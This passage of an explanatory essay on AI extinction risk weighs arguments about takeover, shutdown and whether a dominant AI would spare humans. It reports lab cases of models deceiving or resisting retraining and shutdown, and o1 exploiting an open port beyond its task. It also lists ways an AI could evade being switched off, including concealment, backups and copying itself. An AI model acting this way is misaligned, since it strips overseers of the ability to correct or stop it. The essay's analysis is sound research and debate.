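In laboratory tests, AI models have sometimes deceived or resisted people who were going to retrain, replace or shut them down. Yudkowsky and Soares list many such cases up to August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They also list more ordinary failures, such as models that cheated on programming tasks and chatbots that encouraged the delusions of vulnerable users against the instructions of the companies running them.

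In one hacking exercise, OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. According to AI Frontiers, o1 found a port that someone had left open and used it to start the server, which nobody had trained or asked it to do. It then completed the exercise.

These cases support premise 3, because they show that developers don't always get the behaviour they want. They are weaker evidence for premise 4. The model o1 took an unexpected route to the goal its testers had set, but gained no lasting power. Sceptics also point out that the more alarming behaviour appeared in a small share of runs, in artificial situations where the model may have been playing a role. That objection became harder to apply to every case in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked real companies, but an AI can be misaligned without being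 capable of a takeover.

AI companies usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with NASA's response to the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a silver-plated wire near a leaky cooling pipe, and six of the seven missions that later tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to its cause in that way. Retraining can also teach the wrong lesson. Carlsmith notes that a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

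### Switching it off

Many people object that someone could turn the AI off. They are disputing premise 5, since an AI can't keep power over people who can cut off its electricity. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. By 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues record, he was calling AI an existential risk, although he was thinking mainly of malicious people.

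Pulling the plug works on a program that runs on one machine in one place. The best-known AI models already run in several data centres at once, and a system can become hard to switch off in at least six ways:

| Feature | Why switching it off fails | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | It gains power before anyone reacts | Faster shutdown procedures at data centres |
| Concealment | Nobody notices its power or its harmful aims in time | Tools for examining how models work inside |
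| Backups | Stopping one machine leaves others running | None obvious |
| Dependence | Stopping it also stops services that people need | Plans for running those services without it |
| Defences | It can threaten or attack whoever tries | Better computer security, fewer weapons to seize |
| Copying | It spreads faster than people can remove it | Monitoring of large computing facilities |

Any one of these might be enough for people to lose control of an AI. Dependence will probably come first, because it doesn't require the AI to plan anything. Businesses and governments adopt a useful system, drop the old way of working, and find that switching the system off would hurt their customers or citizens. If half the economy relied on a system, anyone proposing to switch it off would have to justify far larger losses than the CrowdStrike outage caused, to prevent a danger that other people might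 consider imaginary. Users who thought of an AI as a friend or partner might also object.

People who say "we could switch it off" often mean different things by "we". An engineer who is able to shut the system down may not have the authority to do it, and thousands of companies may be telling the government, which does have the authority, that they can't do without the system.

An AI's ability to copy itself is a limited threat because a leading model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so it couldn't hide on home routers like a botnet and keep its full abilities. People might have to shut down large data centres to stop it, which would be very expensive but much easier than shutting down the entire internet. As long as AI systems can't maintain their own power supply and chips, people can also stop them more slowly by no longer doing that maintenance. This doesn't help if people don't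 know that anything is wrong, or if the AI can pay or threaten enough of them to keep working.

### Warnings and checkpoints

Before an AI could threaten everyone, people would have to make a series of decisions that helped it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the "checkpoints" argument. People must build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down. At each point they could choose differently. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a shorter version of the argument, advising people not to build a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off.

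Several checkpoints are safer than one if they fail independently. If people catch the danger at each checkpoint with probability *c*, the chance that they miss it at all *k* of them is

(1 − c)^k

If each of five checkpoints has a 50% chance of missing a danger, and they fail independently, the danger gets past all five about 3% of the time. But a single cause can defeat several checkpoints. An AI that had convinced its makers it was safe would probably find it easier to get resources, access and permission to keep running. In the extreme case, where the success of one deception determines whether all five fail, the chance of missing the danger is still 50%.

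Swoboda and colleagues argue that checkpoints can't be relied on once a superintelligence exists, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. But hacking can't repair a power line, and an AI that depends on human labour will still need it, however clever it is. They also assume a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly everything, but Carlsmith points out that there is a lot of room between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable", and checkpoints may work well against systems in that range.

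Their case against relying on the earliest checkpoint, declining to build a dangerous AI, is better. This checkpoint works only if people recognise the danger in advance and every developer declines. If ten developers could build such an AI and each independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause development of their most powerful systems for six months, and no leading company did.

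The checkpoints argument shows that people have chances to prevent a takeover. Whether they would use them depends partly on whether they get a clear warning. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave openly first, and his probabilities for premises 4 and 5 allow for people learning from this. He gives three reasons not to count on people learning enough. They may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. More capable systems may get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. And some developers may carry on despite the warnings, for profit or because they think the risk is small. He notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and emissions were still a problem more than a century later.

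If Anyone Builds It is more pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any disaster that served as a warning would come from a much weaker system, and that companies could blame it on criminals or on the AI not being clever enough. They cite COVID-19 as a precedent. Experts still debate whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even the possibility should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research was continuing around the world.

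People have sometimes held back from using a technology, however. Accidents at nuclear power stations led several countries to build fewer of them, and scientists have largely avoided cloning humans, even though a simple look at the incentives might suggest they would do it. Carlsmith thinks frightening failures of AI could lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans on some systems.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's response to the warnings so far as a collective shrug. That description was too harsh by the autumn of 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for slower development. Actually slowing down is harder, though, since a company that did it alone would risk losing customers to the others. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk: Will Society Answer?* suggests that many people are still waiting for more evidence because the harm AI has done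 so far is tiny compared with the harm some expect from future systems.

### Other AIs would resist

Other capable AIs would exist alongside a misaligned one. They could watch for intrusions, repair weaknesses in software and help people investigate, as AI agents did for Hugging Face. This also bears on premise 5. Carlsmith, writing in 2021, agrees that an AI trying to seize power would face much stronger defences than existed then, and that its chances would depend as much on those defences as on its own abilities.

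But his argument doesn't depend on a single AI defeating all the others. Many misaligned systems could compete among themselves and still leave people with no influence. He observes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no one person or government rules the world. Rivalry between AI systems protects people only if some of the strong systems support human interests.

That might be hard to arrange. If safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones, people who insist on safe ones will have weaker defenders. Systems trained in similar ways might also share the same faults, and if they do, adding more of them wouldn't add much protection.

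Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to cooperate against humanity, because they could verify one another's intentions and make agreements that people couldn't join. He argues that there would be a balance of power among the machines, but that people would have no part in it. One critic compared this to the legal system, where prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with one another far more often than with any client, yet don't unite against everyone else. The comparison shows that the ability to form a coalition doesn't guarantee that one will form. It is less reassuring about AI, because lawyers belong to the society they would be attacking and would suffer if it collapsed.

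OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission in 2026. But they came from one company and were working on similar tests, so their cooperation is poor evidence about whether AI systems from competing companies, with different goals, would take the same side.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the idea of AI as a rival to humanity. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

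Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. A system may be extremely good at a task and still have little power, because people and organisations decide what it may do. They argue that humans owe their own power more to tools than to raw intelligence. They therefore dispute premise 5, denying that great ability would turn into control over humanity. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, they also find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

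Control in this sense includes much more than giving an AI the right goals. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists audits, monitoring, automatic circuit breakers and limiting each program to the access it needs. Engineers already use such methods, some of which work even if nobody understands the AI's goals. For example, a trading pause halted the flash crash of 2010 without anyone needing to know what each trading program was doing.

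Narayanan and Kapoor also expect society to change slowly, even if AI improves quickly, because organisations take time to adopt new tools. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announces a research organisation that will study these bottlenecks. It calls resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI, and treats alignment as only one defence among several. Narayanan made a similar case in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

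Slow adoption limits the power that people give to AI. If hospitals, banks and armies take decades to hand over important decisions, developers will have time to find faults while the stakes are still low. But slow adoption does little to limit power that an AI takes for itself. For example, nobody at Hugging Face had decided to adopt OpenAI's agents. Capability and power are also harder to separate than they seem, because people have often used skills such as persuasion, hacking and making money to gain power, and an AI can use tools too. For example, a language model that posts on X as Truth Terminal asked for money to rent a server, and its audience sent it cryptocurrency. According to AI Frontiers, it held more than $50 million by September 2025. Having money is still far from ruling people, and Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that gap.

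In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said that the framework was the right way to think about AI's effects unless some break with the past occurred. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives *recursive self-improvement* as an example of such a break. In this process, AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. He takes the possibility seriously, but doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

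Carlsmith's argument doesn't require such a break, although he thinks one would leave people less time to correct mistakes. If AI keeps improving gradually, he and Narayanan disagree mainly about how well institutions would cope with repeated failures. The superforecasters were much closer to Narayanan on that question. If AI research speeds itself up dramatically, then by Narayanan's own condition, the history of electricity and the internet may no longer be a reliable guide.

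## Whether an AI in control would let humans live

Carlsmith's argument ends with humanity out of power, and at that point everyone could still be alive. Extinction would also require the AI to have a reason to kill people, or at least to let them die.

Hinton thinks an AI could arrive at such a reason by itself. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is a step towards another goal, so the AI wouldn't have to want people dead as an end in itself. People might threaten its plans, or be living on something it could use. The AI could also have goals about people that would kill everyone if fulfilled.

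### People as a threat

Soares explains the first of these motives in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on LessWrong. Humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks killing people would probably be easier than guarding against whatever they built next. One reader replied that guarding people would also take few resources, because even several AI guards per person would use far fewer resources than feeding that person.

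An AI's motive to kill humans is strongest if it is only slightly more powerful than humanity, because it might lose a war if it left its opponents alive. A much stronger AI would have little to fear, and one that still needed human workers would lose them by killing people. Conquerors and coup leaders usually leave most people alive, partly because they want a country to govern and customers for its exports. An AI that could do all its own work would need neither.

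Even an AI that killed people to protect itself would have a reason to kill only those who could threaten it. Four thousand islanders without computers or factories can't build a rival superintelligence. An AI might kill them anyway if telling harmless people from dangerous ones took too much effort, but the risk of a rival is a weaker reason to kill the last few thousand people than to kill billions.

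### Land, energy and heat

An AI that had nothing to fear from people might still want the land and other resources they need to live. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that covers the planet with data centres and power stations. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who once wrote that an AI probably wouldn't care much about us either way, but that the resources people are using could be useful for most goals.

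Industry on that scale could kill people through heat alone. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. A warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so if machines added heat equal to a fraction *x* of the absorbed sunlight, the average surface temperature, now about 288 degrees above absolute zero, would eventually rise by roughly

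warming = 288 × ((1 + x)^(1/4) − 1)

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use | Doublings from today | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 terawatts | 6 | 0.7 °C |
| 10% | 12,000 terawatts | 9 | 7 °C |
| 100% | 120,000 terawatts | 13 | 54 °C |

If energy use doubled every year, the rate Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, it would reach the bottom row in about 13 years. The oceans would delay the warming, and extra water vapour in the air would increase it. The formula applies to energy from sources such as nuclear fusion or collectors in space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they take up land.

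An AI might also want the Sun. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and both mass and energy are useful for computing. An AI could surround the Sun with collectors (a *Dyson sphere*), and the Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for sunlight.

This argument assumes that more resources would always help the AI achieve its goals, and that those goals reach far into the future. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time earning money to invest in better chess. Similarly, an AI with a task to finish by Friday would gain nothing from building a Dyson sphere. The argument also assumes that nothing in the AI's goals counts in people's favour.

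### Goals that involve people

Some goals would rule out human life even if resources were plentiful. An AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might dislike people. It might also have learned a distorted interest in them, since people would have featured heavily in its training. An AI that sought approval, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, might rewire everyone's brain to get it. Its victims would be biologically alive, but many people would consider this no better than death.

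This motive requires a more specific goal than indifference does. An AI could want many things that have nothing to do with people, and fewer that require destroying them. But the possibility is hard to dismiss, because the training that might teach an AI to care about people could also teach it to care about them in the wrong way.

### One part in two billion

Many people find it hard to believe that an AI with the whole solar system available would bother to take the Earth's sunlight. The Earth is a disc as seen from the Sun, with a radius *R* of 6.4 million metres, and the sunlight has spread over a sphere with a radius *d* of 150 billion metres by the time it arrives. The share that hits the Earth is therefore

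πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Leaving a gap in the Dyson sphere would cost the AI that fraction of its energy.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky compares expecting a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. That is about the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion as Earth's share of the Sun's output. Arnault can afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

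A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 billion watts, or roughly one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. Growing food wastes most of the light, so feeding everyone would take at least a hundred times more power, but this is still far less than an AI would give up by leaving the Earth all its sunlight.

Suppose that keeping people alive would cost an AI a fraction *c* of its resources, and that it values their survival as much as a fraction *v* of those resources. It spares them if

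v > c

An AI with a *v* of one in a million would leave the Earth all its sunlight. One with a *v* of one in a trillion would take the sunlight but could still keep people in shelters. If *v* is zero, the AI won't give up even 800 billion watts, no matter how large the solar system is.

Some people who want AI developed as fast as possible argued that the size of the solar system would protect us even from an AI that didn't care about us. Yudkowsky's reply refutes that argument, but it doesn't show that *v* would be zero, which he says needs a separate argument.

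Yudkowsky doesn't expect every AI to be content with a few solar panels, though some might be. If an AI escaped to the woods with one panel and left people alone, he writes, its makers would call it a failure and build another. Commercial pressure favours systems that keep working at hard problems. An AI with modest aims might also build a more ambitious successor to save itself effort.

### When sparing people is expensive

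The sunlight calculation leaves out the delay that sparing humans would cause. An AI that wanted to expand as fast as possible would have to stop to move people into shelters, or do its early building away from the Earth. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, but a year's delay would lose the AI less than about a billionth of them. An AI in sole control and in no hurry could easily accept that loss.

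An AI with rivals might not be able to let humans live. Suppose two AIs start with equally large industries that double every year, and one stops growing for a month to build shelters for humans. Its rival will then be 2^(1/12) times as large, or about 6% larger. If they double every month, the rival will be twice as large. A delay that barely affects AIs as a group could therefore decide which of them wins.

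Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, considers such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. In his reply to Soares, he ranks it above weak AIs killing people during the takeover and above AIs having goals that conflict with human survival. He thinks an indifferent AI killing everyone for resources is possible but less likely than any of these. If he is right, the number of AIs matters. Many AIs might keep one another in check, as some sceptics hope, but they might also be too threatened by one another to spare humans.

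### Trade and a good reputation

An AI might let humans live because it could gain from trading with them. The economic theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky replies that the theory assumes both countries continue to exist. An AI would gain by leaving people their land and sunlight only if people used these to make something the AI valued more than what its own machines could make with them. After cars arrived, people didn't keep most of their working horses, because the horses' work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

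An AI that expected to meet alien civilizations might keep humans alive because some of those civilizations might trade for living humans, or be more willing to trust an AI that hadn't killed its makers. It might also worry that someone was testing it. Christiano suggests that a civilization that had kept control of its own AIs could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken control, and reward the kind ones. An AI that couldn't rule this out would have a reason to treat humans well.

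Nobody has observed any of these customers or judges, so it is hard to rely on them, and they might not want living people anyway. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store records of human brains and sell them to aliens. The AI could then kill everyone and still have something to trade. Storing a record takes fewer resources than keeping a person alive, and the AI could offer it to buyers who wanted living humans as well as to those who were merely curious.

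### A little kindness

Christiano's main argument is that an AI would let humans live if it cared about them even very slightly. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and he argues that humanity would happily spend more than that on almost anything, including the welfare of fictional characters and respect for gods that most people don't believe in. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they care at least slightly about weaker creatures. Christiano could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a little about the civilization that made it, but not a chance as low as 10%.

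Yudkowsky argues that even an AI with many small interests would not be likely to include us among them. If Arnault gave $77 each to randomly chosen causes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. This is a good argument about a mind whose interests have nothing to do with people, but it is less convincing about an AI that learned from human writing and was trained to help people, because human survival wouldn't be a random addition to its interests.

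But such training might not make an AI care about people in the right way. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details of how humans came about, and that a very different mind would probably develop something we wouldn't recognise as niceness. Soares thinks an AI may well care a little about something like humans, then replace us with an improved imitation. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature but alter it to stop wild animals suffering.

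Christiano finds this unconvincing. People who want to help another creature usually stop if it objects to the help, and he sees no reason an AI's concern would have to be so much cruder than theirs. After their exchange, Soares became more open to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and change them in some way it preferred.

Even an AI that cared about humans might not let them live. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI that slightly valued humanity might likewise use all its energy for whatever it valued most.

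### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to put numbers on these arguments in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the post that this reader was answering. He estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people would die on average, and there would be about a 25% chance of extinction.

For deaths from industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or competing. That leaves

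0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion because of such a motive. He then raises this a little, because some AIs might care a great deal about people and others might not want to expand quickly.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
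| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share killed is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. His definitions differ from the usual ones. He counts drastic changes to someone's mind without their consent as death, but not copying a mind into a computer if the person agrees. He defines extinction as the takeover leaving nobody alive, in this sense, within 300 years. So he wouldn't call it extinction if every human body died but some people had agreed to be copied.

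The result depends heavily on the 85%. One reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% in the first step gives 12% instead of 68%, which makes extinction the most likely result of a takeover. Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and gave about a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction, apparently also from expansion alone. He gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend one ten-billionth of their resources on people, but thought trade was more likely to give them a motive.

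Another commenter expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The commenter compares this to airliner accidents, arguing that most kill nobody and about half of the deadly ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill half the passengers but not the rest. The commenter adds that people would fight back once the planet began to overheat, and that an AI that had been willing to tolerate them might then decide to exterminate them.

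The same commenter gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From this the commenter concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. If the middle group averages 50%, the sum is

(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

The 89% figure depends on the assumption that no takeover would cause few deaths, which is one of the points in dispute.

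Multiplying Carlsmith's 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment by Greenblatt's original 25% gives about a 1.4% chance of extinction by this route. This is a rough estimate, because Carlsmith and Greenblatt define losing power slightly differently. But it shows how someone can take the danger of a takeover seriously and still think extinction is unlikely.

### Whether intelligence brings concern for people

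In the VentureBeat essay *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, technology journalist Franzen (2026) argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be "intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence". Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt one another.

The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A chess program, for example, examines possible moves and chooses the one that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the same search will find the quickest way to lose. The program's ability to look ahead is unchanged, and that ability doesn't determine whether it plays to win or to lose.

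Understanding people doesn't guarantee concern for them either. A successful con artist may know how much a victim will suffer and go ahead anyway. Franzen's claim might still be right if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them, but philosophers have argued about that for centuries without agreeing. Relying on one answer would be reckless when being wrong could kill everyone.

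However, the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. As a commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out, developers don't pick minds at random. A language model acquires its abilities and its apparent values from much of the same human writing, so the two may well go together in practice, even though a model could have the abilities without the values. That is a better reason for hope than intelligence alone, but it depends on how developers train the model and on whether its values last once it no longer needs anyone's approval.

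Franzen claims that *any* AI powerful enough to threaten us would value our existence, so a single possible exception would refute him. His claim also rules out only deliberate extermination, and an AI could still kill us as a side effect, through waste heat or lost sunlight. An AI could also value humanity's continued existence without valuing most of the people alive today, since a few thousand people in a reserve would be enough to continue the species.

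## Extinction through human use, competition or accident

Franzen worries more that people will use AI to hurt one another, a danger that doesn't depend on the AI's goals. A government could order mass killing and have an obedient AI help. Rival armies could hand so many decisions to fast software that a border clash escalated into nuclear war. Or companies and governments could gradually replace people with AI until nobody with power had a reason to keep them fed.

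### Who means to kill

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out to answer people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask "But how?" They define *omnicide* as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill. Every omnicide fits at least one of their five classes, and one that fits several goes into the first. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which would be slower. They tell one story for each class:

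| Who intends to kill | Story | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber people as workers, customers and voters. Solar panels replace farms because they earn more. | Most of the people still alive, largely from hunger |
| States | Governments program drones to retaliate automatically, and each counterattack sets off another. | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One releases a disease and tries to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. | Most people |
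| Individuals | Small groups that want humanity dead rehearse their attacks in simulated worlds. | Most people or everyone |
| An AI | AI systems win a war with human allies, build an economy that runs without people, then use living things as raw material. | Everyone |

The timetable already looks too fast. In the first story, humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027, but factories made only about 16,000 in 2025. A delay wouldn't make the stories impossible. A bigger problem is that only the last story explains how the final survivors die, and by then an AI has already taken over. If "almost everyone" in the last column means 99%, 82 million people survive.

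*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin's report on catastrophes that result from human decisions, shows a similar gap between plausibility and severity. Martin rates war as moderately plausible and highly severe. He rates "decay", in which society becomes more fragile without a single decisive disaster, as highly plausible but less severe, because it has no obvious path to existential catastrophe unless dangerous weapons spread. These ratings are first impressions. The report also draws on a 2019 survey in which researchers, going by the medians, put about 40% of the probability on war, misuse and "other" scenarios. Their median confidence in these estimates was 2 out of 7.

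### Deliberate mass killing

A state that uses AI to kill on a huge scale normally wants its own people to survive. The company in Critch and Tsimerman's story also wants this, and vaccinates its staff. For either to cause extinction, its plan would have to go wrong. For example, the vaccine might fail, or the enemy might retaliate with a weapon of its own.

A small group that wants everyone dead has no such reason to stop. Critch and Tsimerman suggest motives including revenge for past atrocities, ending human suffering, and leaving the world to AI. Groups with apocalyptic aims have existed, but they have lacked skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempted biological attacks apparently killed nobody. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

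AI might supply some of the missing skill. Martin considers biological weapons and cyberattacks the most worrying uses in the near term, partly because AI can help with the software side of the work and make such weapons available to more people. If *n* groups are able to attempt an attack and each independently has a chance *q* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

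If *q* is one in ten thousand (an invented figure), the total chance is 0.1% with ten groups and about 9.5% with a thousand. Wider access can therefore raise the danger almost a hundredfold even if no group's plan improves.

But the *q* for killing everyone is far lower than the *q* for killing millions, because human attackers would have to reach isolated communities while hunger and disease weakened the attackers too. Unless a self-sufficient AI could kill the remaining survivors, this route most plausibly ends in a global catastrophe rather than extinction.

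Preventing such attacks carries its own risk. Martin warns that governments might introduce intensive surveillance to stop terrorists, for good reasons, and then extend it to everything else. If this led to a dictatorship that nobody could remove, most of humanity would be permanently disempowered by other people.

### Faster decisions in a nuclear crisis

Armed drones that choose their own targets are the best-known military use of AI. In about 2022, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers who study global catastrophes, discussed an estimate that a swarm of $100 drones could cause 100,000 casualties for about $40 million. They doubted, however, that swarms would soon be able to kill a million people. If half the drones succeed, as the estimate assumes, killing everyone alive would take about 16 billion of them, a thousand times as many as factories made in 2025.

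They are more worried about AI in and around nuclear weapons. They discuss the same routes as RAND (AI in launch decisions, false information and hacked control systems), along with three less direct ones:

- AI could speed up a crisis and leave leaders less time to think.
- It could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as a power grid.
- It could locate hidden submarines, which might tempt their enemy to strike first.

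Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons. That promise covers the order to launch, but not the information used to make the decision. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A better system might have avoided the error, but an officer who had come to trust the system and had even less time might not have questioned the warning.

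In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave in such crises by having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had chosen it knew the change was an accident.

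Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side back down. All-out nuclear attacks happened rarely, and no model ever gave in or withdrew. One model that was passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, between 8% and 23% of each model's answers recommended a nuclear option, but most of these were threats. The model that most often recommended using nuclear weapons did so in 1.9% of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, which it did in 58% of its answers.

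The low rate of nuclear use is somewhat reassuring, but the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. A leader who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because of their designs. Each of Payne's games produced a winner, by knockout or on the final balance between the two sides, which may favour players who refuse to back down. Jensen and colleagues instead asked separate questions. Neither study shows what a president or general would do with the advice, and AI companies have since released newer models. The results are a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but we can't infer from them how likely a war is.

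The drones in Critch and Tsimerman's story of war between states need no advice, because their governments have fixed the rules for retaliation beforehand. Suppose each attack triggers *r* further attacks on average. If *r* is below one, the expected total, including the first attack, is

1 / (1 − r)

| Further attacks triggered by each attack | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
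| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit until weapons run out |

A person who can pause and call the other side lowers *r*. Automation that removes this person can therefore turn a contained clash into a war without making any weapon more powerful.

Even an unlimited nuclear exchange would end when the weapons ran out, and today's arsenals would probably leave many survivors. Critch and Tsimerman add that machines could keep fighting as the people who built them died. That could prolong the war, but to cause extinction the machines would also have to keep making weapons and attack people everywhere, including in neutral countries. There is no obvious reason why a system built to defend a border would search for villages on a distant island. Martin suggests that war could also cause extinction because AI might help countries invent weapons more destructive than nuclear ones.

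### Slow damage and sudden collapse

A nuclear war would be a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses *decisive* for the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanent decline. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller harms build up and weaken society until another shock, possibly a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse.

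She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake images and messages have made it hard for people to agree on facts, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch almost everyone. People might cope with any one of these problems, but a city whose residents are out of work and distrust official announcements will handle a long blackout worse than a city without those problems would.

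Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission does little harm but the total can be dangerous. The comparison explains how harms that look merely "social" could contribute to an existential catastrophe. It doesn't show that society would fail to repair the damage as it accumulated, and her scenario ends in collapse, not extinction. Extinction would require another disaster, or conditions so poor that the number of survivors kept falling.

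### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual route in which nothing has to collapse. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did the work, most people would no longer earn wages and would have less to spend.

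Governments that live on oil money need less from taxpayers, so they have less reason to listen to the public. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might likewise have less reason to listen. It might also have automated police, whereas even the harshest dictators have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse.

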